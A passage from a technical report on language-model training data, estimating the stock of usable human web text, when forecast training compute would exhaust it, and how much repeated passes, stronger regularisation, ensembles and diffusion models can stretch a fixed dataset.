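| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek, 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 4.5x |
| Llama 4 Scout, Meta, 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,400 | 11x |
| Qwen 3 (largest), Alibaba, 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 9x |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 4.9x |

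Every model in the table exceeds the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters, but the small dense models are weak evidence of total demand for data. A developer can overtrain its smaller models on the text it collected for its largest one. Meta, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on roughly the same number of tokens. The largest run therefore determines how much text a developer needs, and Llama 3 405B was close to Meta's own estimate of the optimum.

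The sparse models' ratios of 400 to 2,400 are harder to interpret, because sparsity alone would not explain them under any of the estimates above if a dense model's best ratio is between 16 and 40. Serving costs could explain much of the rest. These models were also trained in fairly small runs of about 3e24 to 5e24 FLOP, around a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Their developers already had more text than a compute-optimal run of that size could use. A developer with 100 times the compute might want the same ratio but would need ten times as many tokens to keep it.

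### How far the 20-to-1 rule is off

The next table shows what several of these ratios would mean for larger runs.

| Basis for the ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Trillions of tokens at 5e26 FLOP | At 5e27 FLOP | At 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 experiments, fitted directly | 16 | 37 | 115 | 730 |
| The 20-to-1 rule | 20 | 41 | 130 | 820 |
| Dense model, serving compute equal to training compute | 140 | 110 | 340 | 2,200 |
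| Nesov's sparse model | 240 | 140 | 450 | 2,800 |
| Same ratio as DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 180 | 580 | 3,700 |

The rule is about right for a dense model whose developer wants the lowest loss from its training compute, whatever the model costs to run, though it could be slightly too high if the data is good. It is too low for a sparse model with many users. The smallest estimate of the sparsity effect multiplies the number of tokens by about 1.5, and DeepSeek-V3's ratio multiplies it by 4.5. Heavy use and high sparsity together could justify even more tokens, but frontier developers are unlikely to have that much suitable text.

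A developer would choose these higher figures if text were plentiful. A developer with less text can train a larger or less sparse model and accept higher serving costs. The ratio also determines how much compute a given dataset can support. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of about 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, at 20 tokens per parameter, but only 4e25 FLOP at 240.

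## When would forecast compute outrun the supply of human text?

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest run will need as much text as the whole indexed web (the pages that search engines list) in the second half of 2028. At 2.5x a year, this would happen around the end of 2030. Both dates assume that models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter and that the web holds about 500 trillion tokens, all of them usable, but only once. The shortage could come a year or more earlier, because much of the web is unfit for training and developers who overtrain their models (use more tokens per parameter) need more text for the same compute. The best-known forecast, from researchers at Epoch AI, places the shortage between 2026 and 2032.

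### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so researchers have to infer its size. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made an early estimate, and a paper with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of it.

For the revised version, they estimated how many pages Google indexes. They chose 100 words, measured how common each one is in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one in a thousand pages in the sample and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index would have about 250 billion pages.

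Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, has about 75 billion distinct addresses. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 2,000 per page. At that length, the uncertainty in the number of pages alone gives a range of 200 trillion to 2,400 trillion tokens.

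Google's numbers are not very reliable. Its API, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as its search page. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English, but another estimate for the whole web is 20%, and correcting for this could raise the total by a factor of up to 2.25. Neither problem is large compared with the interval.

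"Will we run out of data?" estimates that Common Crawl alone contains 130 trillion tokens. Nesov cites a figure of 240 trillion, which may be higher because it includes more duplicates. For the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach, the paper estimates 3,100 trillion.

### How much of it is usable

Raw web text includes menus, advertisements, spam and many copies of the same page. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of it is good enough for training, which would leave 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Epoch AI reports that the makers of FineWeb, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, kept about 15% of the tokens, which is near the lower end of the 10% to 40% range.

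The length of web pages also suggests heavy losses. A thousand random pages from RefinedWeb averaged about 640 tokens, a third of the 2,000 implied for the raw web. The two sets contain different pages, so this is only a rough check.

The researchers then multiply the stock by two to five, because a model can learn something from text it has already processed. Using middle values, they estimate the "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 20% × 3), with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

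With these middle values, the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes only about 100 trillion tokens of good, unique text. The rest is the assumed value of training on that text again.

How much text survives filtering also depends partly on how strict the developer chooses to be. A developer with more text than it can process loses nothing by filtering strictly, but one running short may do better to keep mediocre pages. The gain from more careful selection is often modest. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, better selection helped about as much as making the dataset 20% larger. The experiment doesn't show that the text FineWeb discarded would be worth using, since that text includes a lot of rubbish.

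### Two projections of demand

To forecast when developers will need the whole stock of human text, Villalobos and colleagues combine two projections. One extends the past growth of training datasets, and the other applies the 20-to-1 rule to a forecast of training compute.

Together, these give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year in which a training run uses the full effective stock. With compute-optimal training, a run of 5e28 FLOP would use the full stock, and the researchers expected a run of that size in 2028. By the compute-optimal rule, such a run needs about 410 trillion tokens, while 300 trillion tokens would support a run of only 2.7e28 FLOP. Growth in the stock between 2024 and 2028 could account for most of the difference.

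Extrapolating past dataset growth gives an earlier date than the compute forecast does. Epoch AI found in *AI in 2030* that the datasets of frontier language models had grown 2.7x a year. Llama 4 Scout, released in spring 2025, was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the most of any model discussed earlier. If datasets kept growing at the same rate from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2027 and 500 trillion in late 2027.

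But if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, 5x as much compute each year requires only 2.2x as many tokens. For datasets to have grown 2.7x a year, tokens per parameter must also have risen by nearly 1.5x a year. Some of that rise came from the one-time move to about 20 tokens per parameter after 2022, and a frontier developer would need a good reason to keep raising the ratio as text became scarce. The projection from compute is therefore probably the better guide to how much text the largest runs will use.

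### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stocks of good text and ordinary web text separately. For good text, they added up digitised books, scientific papers and public code. Sources of these kinds made up 30% to 50% of developers' datasets at the time, so they scaled the total up to get 9 trillion words (90% interval: 4.6 to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens. They expected datasets to reach that size in 2024.

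"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) combined five estimates of the stock of ordinary text, from the contents of Common Crawl to all digitally recorded human speech. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with an interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The paper relates this range to who could collect the text. A single rich company might get 100 trillion words, all technology companies together 1,000 trillion, and all of humanity 10,000 trillion if it recorded every call, message and meeting. The median date for exhausting the stock was 2032 if datasets kept growing as before, and 2040 if available compute determined their growth.

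The forecast of demand for high-quality text was fairly accurate. By 2024 the largest known datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, more than the paper's estimate of 11 trillion for the total supply. Developers did not run out, because the supply was far larger than estimated.

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the revision to two later findings. The first is that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. The second is that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes raise the old figure of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, a little below the new central estimate.

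A stock of text 30 times as large supports a training run with 900 times the compute, since the model grows along with the data. At 4x or 5x a year, compute takes four to five years to grow that much, so the forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028. The old forecast was still circulating in April 2024, when Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index had used Epoch AI's earlier results to say that companies could run out of text within months. Epoch AI was already preparing the revision by then and thought there was enough text for another five or six years.

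Since then, the published dates have hardly changed. In September 2025, Epoch AI put the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same range as in 2024, and said that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. The Living Library's summary of the 2026 AI Index repeats the exhaustion dates of 2026 to 2032 and reports growing concern among leading researchers about "peak data". These repeated figures add little evidence because they all seem to come from the 2024 analysis.

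### The calculation with current estimates

With r tokens per parameter, a stock of D tokens used once supports a run of

C = 6D²/r.

If the largest run starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches that size after

t = ln(C/C₀) / ln(g) years.

Training on 500 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter would take 7.5e28 FLOP, or 150 times the estimate for Grok 4. If compute grows 5x a year, the recent trend on Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest run would reach that level 3.1 years after July 2025. At 2.5x a year, it would take 5.5 years. Chip sales are growing at this slower rate, so the second case assumes that the largest run no longer takes a rising share of new chips.

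The table repeats this for other stocks and for 100 tokens per parameter, a plausible ratio for a model with many users.

| Text stock, in trillions of tokens | Tokens per parameter | Largest run, in FLOP | Years from July 2025 at 5x a year | Years from July 2025 at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3e27 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 6e26 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 20 | 2.7e28 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
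| 300 | 100 | 5.4e27 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 20 | 7.5e28 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.5e28 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3e29 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6e28 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

In the table, forecast compute outruns the supply of human text between 2025 and 2032. A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date by 2.9 years if compute grows 5x a year and by five years if it grows 2.5x. Halving the growth rate moves the date about as much as any other change in the table, at least for the larger stocks.

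The rows for 100 trillion tokens roughly represent using all the good text on the indexed web once. On the 5x trend, that text would have run short in August 2026, even at 20 tokens per parameter. Without published estimates for the frontier runs of 2026, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reached this point. If they have, they are presumably repeating their best text or adding other data.

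The 500 trillion figure is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier work. In August 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the indexed web would support a training run of up to 8e28 FLOP, and that compute growing 4x a year would reach that level in about five years. Growth at the same rate from Grok 4's training compute would reach it in early 2029, almost the same date.

Money and text may run short at about the same scale. A run of around 1e29 FLOP in 2030 looked affordable without a transformed economy, and it would need about 580 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole indexed web. If budgets stop growing before then, the supply of text might never be the main constraint on a compute-optimal run, provided that repeated text is worth as much as assumed in the effective stock.

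### How overtraining moves the date

Multiplying the number of tokens per parameter by k divides the compute that a given stock of text can support by k. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it outruns the stock ln(k)/ln(g) years earlier. At 5x annual growth, going from 20 to 100 tokens per parameter therefore brings the date forward by exactly one year.

Villalobos and colleagues tried to work out how far developers would go. In their model, a developer sells D_inf tokens to users at a price P each and tries to maximise

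profit = D_inf × (P − 2N) − 6ND,

with all costs measured in compute. The developer has a fixed total budget for training and serving. Demand rises as the model improves and falls as the price rises:

D_inf = constant × (L − E)^(−q) × P^(−h).

L − E is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, q measures how much users care about quality, and h measures how much they care about price. The researchers argue that q must be above about 7. The removable loss of a compute-optimal model is roughly proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute, so with a smaller q, demand would grow more slowly than compute and larger models wouldn't pay for themselves.

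With q = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model stays close to 20 tokens per parameter. With h = 2, users are more sensitive to price, so smaller models become more attractive and the most profitable ratio is about five times as high. With q = 10 and h = 2.4, the ratio keeps rising with compute and reaches 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the usual ratio, at 5e25 FLOP. In the 2024 forecast, developers use up the stock of human text by 2027 in the fivefold case and by 2025 in the hundredfold case.

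The researchers chose these values of q and h as illustrations and did not measure them. The hundredfold case now looks wrong for frontier runs. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, but used only 4e24 FLOP. At Grok 4's compute, 2,000 tokens per parameter would have required about 410 trillion tokens, ten times Scout's total.

It is more realistic to assume that the largest runs would use 1.5 to 4.5 times as many tokens, the range estimated earlier for sparse and heavily used models. With a stock of 500 trillion tokens and 5x growth, compute would then outrun the supply of text between autumn 2026 and early 2028, instead of in the second half of 2028. After that, a developer would have to use a lower ratio.

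### Growth of the web

People write new text too slowly to change the forecast much. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor that the amount of data on the internet was growing about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was growing 200%.

Even 7% may be too high for the text that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues found that Google's index had fluctuated around a stable size for a decade, even though the number of internet users was growing 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages 2.6%. One possible reason is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also limit its index to save money, or the methods may miss growth outside Western countries. The researchers therefore allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year.

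If the stock grows by a factor s each year, the compute it supports grows by s², and the date becomes

t = ln(C/C₀) / (ln(g) − 2 ln(s)).

With a stock of 500 trillion tokens and training at 20 tokens per parameter, 7% annual growth in the stock delays the shortage by about three and a half months if compute grows 5x a year, and by nearly a year if compute grows 2.5x a year. This assumes that people write the new text. If AI models write a growing share of the web, the stock of human text will grow more slowly than the web.

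### Private text

Social media posts, messages and emails contain far more text than developers have used. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook's posts and comments contain about 100 trillion tokens and Twitter's contain 17 trillion. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, they divided each platform's text by its share of web traffic and averaged the results. The average was about 760 trillion tokens, but the totals calculated from individual platforms ranged from 140 to 3,000 trillion.

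For instant messages, they started from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. At 4.5 tokens per message, that makes about 165 trillion tokens a year and a total stock of over 1,000 trillion. The average message in their sample had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at their own conversion rate, so the stock could be about 50% larger. But they consider such figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

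They calculate that adding all this text would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They start from a high estimate of the indexed web, around 1,000 trillion tokens, which private text would triple. Starting from 500 trillion tokens instead, an increase to 3,000 trillion would delay the shortage by 2.2 years if compute grows 5x a year.

No developer is likely to get all of it. Using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and much of the text is too short or trivial to be very useful for training. The platforms also belong to competing companies. If Meta alone added Facebook's 100 trillion tokens to the indexed web, compute on the 5x trend would outrun the supply less than three months later than it otherwise would.

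### Copyright and access

A developer may be able to read a page without having the right to train on it. Epoch AI argued in August 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of training text significantly, although the US debate over whether training counts as "fair use" was still open. Many individual authors own the rights to their posts, but they would struggle to prove that a developer had used the posts and may not want a long lawsuit. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences. OpenAI had already reached agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media.

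The argument about individual authors is the weaker part because it depends on their rights being hard to enforce. That could change if courts required developers to disclose their training data or let authors sue as a group. Website owners can also act without a court by blocking the programs that collect pages. Blocking can't remove copies developers already have, so it mainly reduces the supply of new text and favours companies that collected theirs early.

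Losing access to part of the web would bring the shortage forward only modestly. If blocks and lawsuits removed a quarter of the text, the largest training run the rest could support would shrink by 44%. With compute growing 5x a year, the shortage would arrive about four months earlier. Losing half the text would bring it forward by about ten months.

Copyright restrictions would affect the quality of training data more than its quantity. Epoch AI expected them to fall most heavily on books and reputable news outlets. By the 2022 estimates, all digitised books and scientific papers together contain between 1.2 and 2.8 trillion words, or at most 3.5 trillion tokens. That is less than 1% of the indexed web, so excluding all of them would not change the dates in the table. A model trained without them might still have much less knowledge of law, medicine or history than you would expect from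 its loss on ordinary web text.

### After the text runs short

More compute would still be useful after developers had used the whole stock of human text, because they could train a larger model on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, before the gains level off, this "undertraining" could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would if model size and data grew in balance.

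The corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues shows how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose that a developer has 300 trillion tokens and has already trained the best model for that amount of text:

| Increase in compute, all spent on a larger model | Equivalent increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10x | 6x |
| 100x | 19x |
| 1,000x | 34x |
| Unlimited | 56x |

The first tenfold increase loses little, so an outsider might not notice the shortage in the models' performance for a year or so after it begins. The next tenfold increase is worth only about as much as tripling compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could sustain progress, at a declining rate, for three to six more years. The larger models would also cost more to serve.

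Better training methods could also reduce the need for text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 2.5x a year, with an interval from 1.3x to 6.3x. Some of this comes from learning more from each token, but nobody knows how much. To fully offset compute growth of 5x a year, developers would have to get 2.2 times as much from each token as the year before, nearly the 2.5x estimated for all algorithmic improvements combined.

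## How much is gained by training on the same data again?

Training on a dataset up to about four times is worth nearly as much as training once on the same total amount of new text. After tens of passes, more repetition adds almost nothing with ordinary training methods. If developers could use the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, repetition would let a run of 2e29 FLOP keep nearly all the value of its compute. With only 100 trillion good tokens, the same run would keep about half. Stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and ensembles of models can get several times more out of a fixed dataset, but the best-documented tests used small datasets and a lot of compute per token.

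### The falling value of repeated text

Developers trained most early large language models on their data only once, and researchers at the time mostly advised against repeating it. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), researchers warned that models would memorise repeated text and do worse on new text, which encouraged developers to remove duplicates aggressively.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with more than 400 training runs, using models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same data. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. The model that saw 44 billion different tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the model that saw no repeated data.

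That difference matters because most of the loss would remain however good the model was. By the team's loss formula, a 0.5% higher loss is equivalent to wasting about 17% of the compute. Repeating data is still worthwhile for a developer with no other text.

To put a value on repetition, the researchers assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. With U unique tokens and R repetitions (passes minus one), the whole run is then worth

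D' = U × (1 + (1−δ) + (1−δ)² + … + (1−δ)^R).

D' is the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. When δ is small, this sum is close to

D' = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)), where R\* = (1−δ)/δ.

If R is much smaller than R\*, D' is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones. If R is much larger, D' levels off at U × (1 + R\*). A fit to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and that even unlimited repetition is worth no more than having 16.4 times as many unique tokens.

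Extra parameters also lose value, and they do so faster than repeated data. Muennighoff and colleagues apply the same formula to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for a single pass, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. They therefore recommend putting more of any additional compute into passes than into model size. To test this, they used 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3e21 FLOP to train a model with 27% fewer parameters than the usual scaling law gives, for more passes. It reached a lower loss than the model sized by that law.

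### What repetition would add to the web

The table applies the formula to 500 trillion unique tokens. Each run has one parameter for every 20 tokens it processes, so its compute is 0.3D², where D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The last column gives the compute that a run on fresh text would need to reach the same loss, after discounting both the repeated tokens and the extra parameters.

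| Passes | Tokens processed, in trillions | Effective tokens, in trillions | Compute of the run, in FLOP | Equivalent compute with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 7.5e28 | 7.5e28 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,860 | 1.2e30 | 9.2e29 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3,910 | 7.5e30 | 3.1e30 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 7,580 | 1.2e32 | 6.7e30 |

Four passes over the text let it support 16 times as much compute. That postpones the shortage by 1.7 years if training compute grows 5x a year, or by three years if it grows 2.5x a year. Ten passes would postpone it by 2.9 or five years, but would waste more than half the compute. Going from ten to forty passes increases the compute 16-fold but only doubles its value.

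Forecast runs for 2030 would not need that many passes over the whole web. They might over the good part of it:

| Unique tokens | Run, in FLOP | Passes | Share of compute that keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion | 2e29 | 1.6 | 97% |
| 500 trillion | 1.6e30 | 4.6 | 72% |
| 100 trillion | 2e29 | 8.2 | 50% |
| 100 trillion | 1.6e30 | 23 | 14% |

So the amount of usable text matters more than exactly how much a second or third pass helps. In the last case, training a model half the size for twice as many passes would raise the share only to about 15%.

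Villalobos and colleagues were more cautious when they estimated the effective stock of text. They took a maximum gain of 3x to 15x from Muennighoff and colleagues' work, then lowered the upper end to 5x because reaching 15x would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. By the formula above, a fivefold gain takes fewer than six passes, so developers could repeat data somewhat more than the forecast assumes.

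### How well the runs determine the formula

The researchers fitted several versions of the formula to the same 182 runs, and the value of R\* depends heavily on the version. The next table shows what three versions imply for 500 trillion unique tokens. R² is the share of the variation between runs that each version explains.

| Version | R² | Effective tokens after 4 passes, in trillions | After 10 passes | After unlimited passes |
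|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeated tokens lose value | 0.74 | 1,440 | 1,890 | 1,960 |
| Main formula | 0.78 | 1,860 | 3,910 | 8,190 |
| Exact series instead of the approximation | 0.81 | 1,970 | 4,770 | 48,000 |

The exact series fits slightly better than the main formula, but its ceiling is about six times as high. It offsets this by giving extra parameters much less value, so the two formulas' predicted losses differ less than their token counts. Matching the ten-pass run above with fresh text would take 2.6e30 FLOP under the top version, 3.1e30 under the main formula and 1.7e30 under the exact series. "Effective tokens" is a convenient unit, but the experiments can't cleanly separate the declining value of repeated text from that of extra parameters.

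All these versions also assume that repetition never does harm, but in the experiments it sometimes did. With 100 million unique tokens, loss was lowest with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a compute-optimal single pass, which took about 7,000 times the compute. Beyond that, loss rose because the model overfitted, meaning it kept getting better at predicting its training text while getting worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit because they expected better regularisation to prevent the harm.

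### Choosing which text to repeat

A developer can repeat its best text and leave out the worst, which can work better than using all of its text once. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of a dataset that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained a new model on nearly two passes through it. That model did better on language tasks than one trained on unfiltered text. Removing duplicates and making four passes through what remained did not help.

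Repeating a small part of the data very often is riskier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made the model significantly worse. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes a related problem for developers who choose their mixture of sources in small experiments. If a high-quality source stays at 10% of the mixture while the training budget grows a hundredfold, the model trains on that source a hundred times as often, so a proportion that worked well in the small experiment may cause overfitting in the real run.

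Developers with a limited supply of prose can also train on programming code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code without lowering average scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and then making four passes over it, which gives eight times as many useful tokens. This helps a developer working in a language with little text, but it would help much less at the frontier, where 250 trillion tokens of code would be hard to find.

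The limit of about four passes does not apply to fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that adapts a model to particular tasks. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes through a few examples of long reasoning with one pass through many examples, using the same number of updates. Repetition could work better even when more examples were available. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because a model that has already learned the language may only need to learn a format or habit from such examples.

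### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. Most of their tests used 200 million tokens of web text. They first reproduced the overfitting. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

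They then increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, making it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size, overfitting no longer set a limit, and the loss fell steadily as model size increased. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the 20-to-1 rule recommends for that much text. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

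Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They suggest, based on earlier theory, that a text contains many useful patterns and each model tends to learn only some of them. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) offers another possible explanation: long training on the same data amplifies noise specific to one model or one data order. In its language-model experiments, averaging reduced the late rise in loss and let training continue for longer.

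Kim and colleagues expressed these gains in terms of data by calculating how many times more text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. That method already includes repeated passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
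|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29x | 2.09x |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17x | 3.75x |

The loss of 3.75 for ordinary settings is the best the team found by trying different model sizes. The other two losses are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The last column is more reliable because it describes models the team trained. The improvement also carried over to three simple question-answering tests, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. The researchers finished choosing their methods before they looked at any test scores.

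The paper's most striking figure, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, is less convincing because the models being compared were trained with different settings. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the 73-billion-token model used an earlier paper's settings, and switching to smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Repeated passes over the data added only 1.3 points, and averaging eight models added 4.8. If the larger run had also used better settings, the gain in data efficiency would probably have been much smaller.

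### What the extra efficiency costs

These methods reduce the data needed but require far more compute. A compute-optimal single pass through 200 million tokens takes about 1.2e16 FLOP. The best ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made 16 passes through the data, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training took 1.3e20 FLOP, or about 11,000 times as much. At the same multiple, training on 500 trillion tokens would take 8e32 FLOP, about 500 times the compute of the run that growth of 5x a year would produce by mid-2030.

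An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, since every member has to process every request. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate others, removes most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed this with the original data, and trained a new model the size of a single member. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

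Ensembles do have one practical advantage for a very large developer, which is that their members train independently and can run in different data centers without exchanging results at every step.

Time may be a tighter limit than compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size strongly affects how much a model gains from repetition, and that the best settings under unlimited compute can require too many sequential updates to finish in a reasonable time. A 120-layer model needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, as calculated earlier. At that speed, ten passes through 500 trillion tokens would take at least 62 days with batches of 4 million tokens, or at least 20 months with batches a tenth as large.

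The same study also improved results with changes that add little or no compute, such as cutting the text into different sequences on each pass so that the model never sees exactly the same example twice. These changes are therefore more likely than ensembles to be adopted in large runs.

### Diffusion models

A different way of training may also get more from repeated text. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it has the same predictions to make on every pass through a document. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model has new predictions to make from the same document.

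*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models trained on limited data. Near the compute-optimal point, the autoregressive models had the lower loss. With more passes over the data, they soon stopped improving and began to overfit, while the diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. The paper derives a formula for the amount of compute at which diffusion overtakes. Diffusion is thus worse when data are plentiful and becomes attractive only when a developer has far more compute than an autoregressive model can use effectively on the available text.

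How diffusion models compare with autoregressive models depends on how well researchers trained the autoregressive models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that most of the diffusion models' advantage came from hiding tokens at random rather than from the diffusion objective. Autoregressive models did as well or better when trained with similar random disruption and stronger weight decay. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that ordinary regularisation settings are far too weak for repeated data. The evidence therefore supports adding randomness and regularisation when training for a long time on the same text, but it gives developers little reason to abandon autoregressive models.

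### Whether a model can be too large for its data

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot represent overfitting, but two papers from May 2026 account for it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats repeated tokens as fresh, then adds a penalty that rises with the number of repetitions, so repetition both helps and harms. The penalty grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique data, so it is greatest for large models trained on small datasets.

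Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use a different formula. With N parameters, D tokens processed and U unique tokens, they define

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ.

The terms represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. (Here δ is an exponent, unrelated to the δ above.) The loss is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h),

where L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses every token with equal probability. The loss rises whenever h rises, so the best model is the one with the smallest h.

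Suppose that compute is unlimited and the developer makes as many passes as it likes. D becomes very large and the middle term disappears. A larger model reduces the first term but increases the overfitting term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αa/N^α = γc × N^γ/U^δ,

and therefore

N\* = (αa × U^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ)).

N\* is finite, and increasing a model's size beyond it raises the loss however long the model trains. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, by contrast, extra parameters gradually stop lowering the loss but never raise it.

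Bryant and Liu refitted their constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. With these constants, the formula gives a best model size of about 130 million parameters for 100 million unique tokens. The best models in the original experiments had roughly 140 to 420 million, so the formula is about right at that data size, though this is not an independent test because the constants were fitted to those runs. For the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used, the formula gives about 220 million parameters, which is consistent with their finding that 1.4 billion were too many under ordinary settings.

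With tuned weight decay, however, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than one with 600 million. The best model size therefore depends on the training method as well as the data. Bryant and Liu acknowledge that their constants apply to only one training method at a time. A developer whose loss rises with model size should try stronger regularisation before concluding that the model is too large.

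The formula also gives strange results at frontier scale. With the refitted constants, N\* grows as U^0.72, while the 20-to-1 rule makes model size grow in proportion to the data. For 500 trillion tokens, N\* is about 9 trillion parameters, even though the rule gives 25 trillion for a single pass. The term for short training is also close to zero after one pass, so further passes would add almost nothing. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula treats four passes through the same text as equivalent to 1,860 trillion fresh tokens.

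Neither formula is accurate enough to settle how much is gained by repeating data. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the loss of held-out runs from the Muennighoff experiments with typical errors of about 5% to 6%, compared with 7% to 8% for the older formula. Both errors are much larger than the measured effect of repetition, since making four passes over the data raised the loss by only 0.5% compared with training on the same amount of new data.

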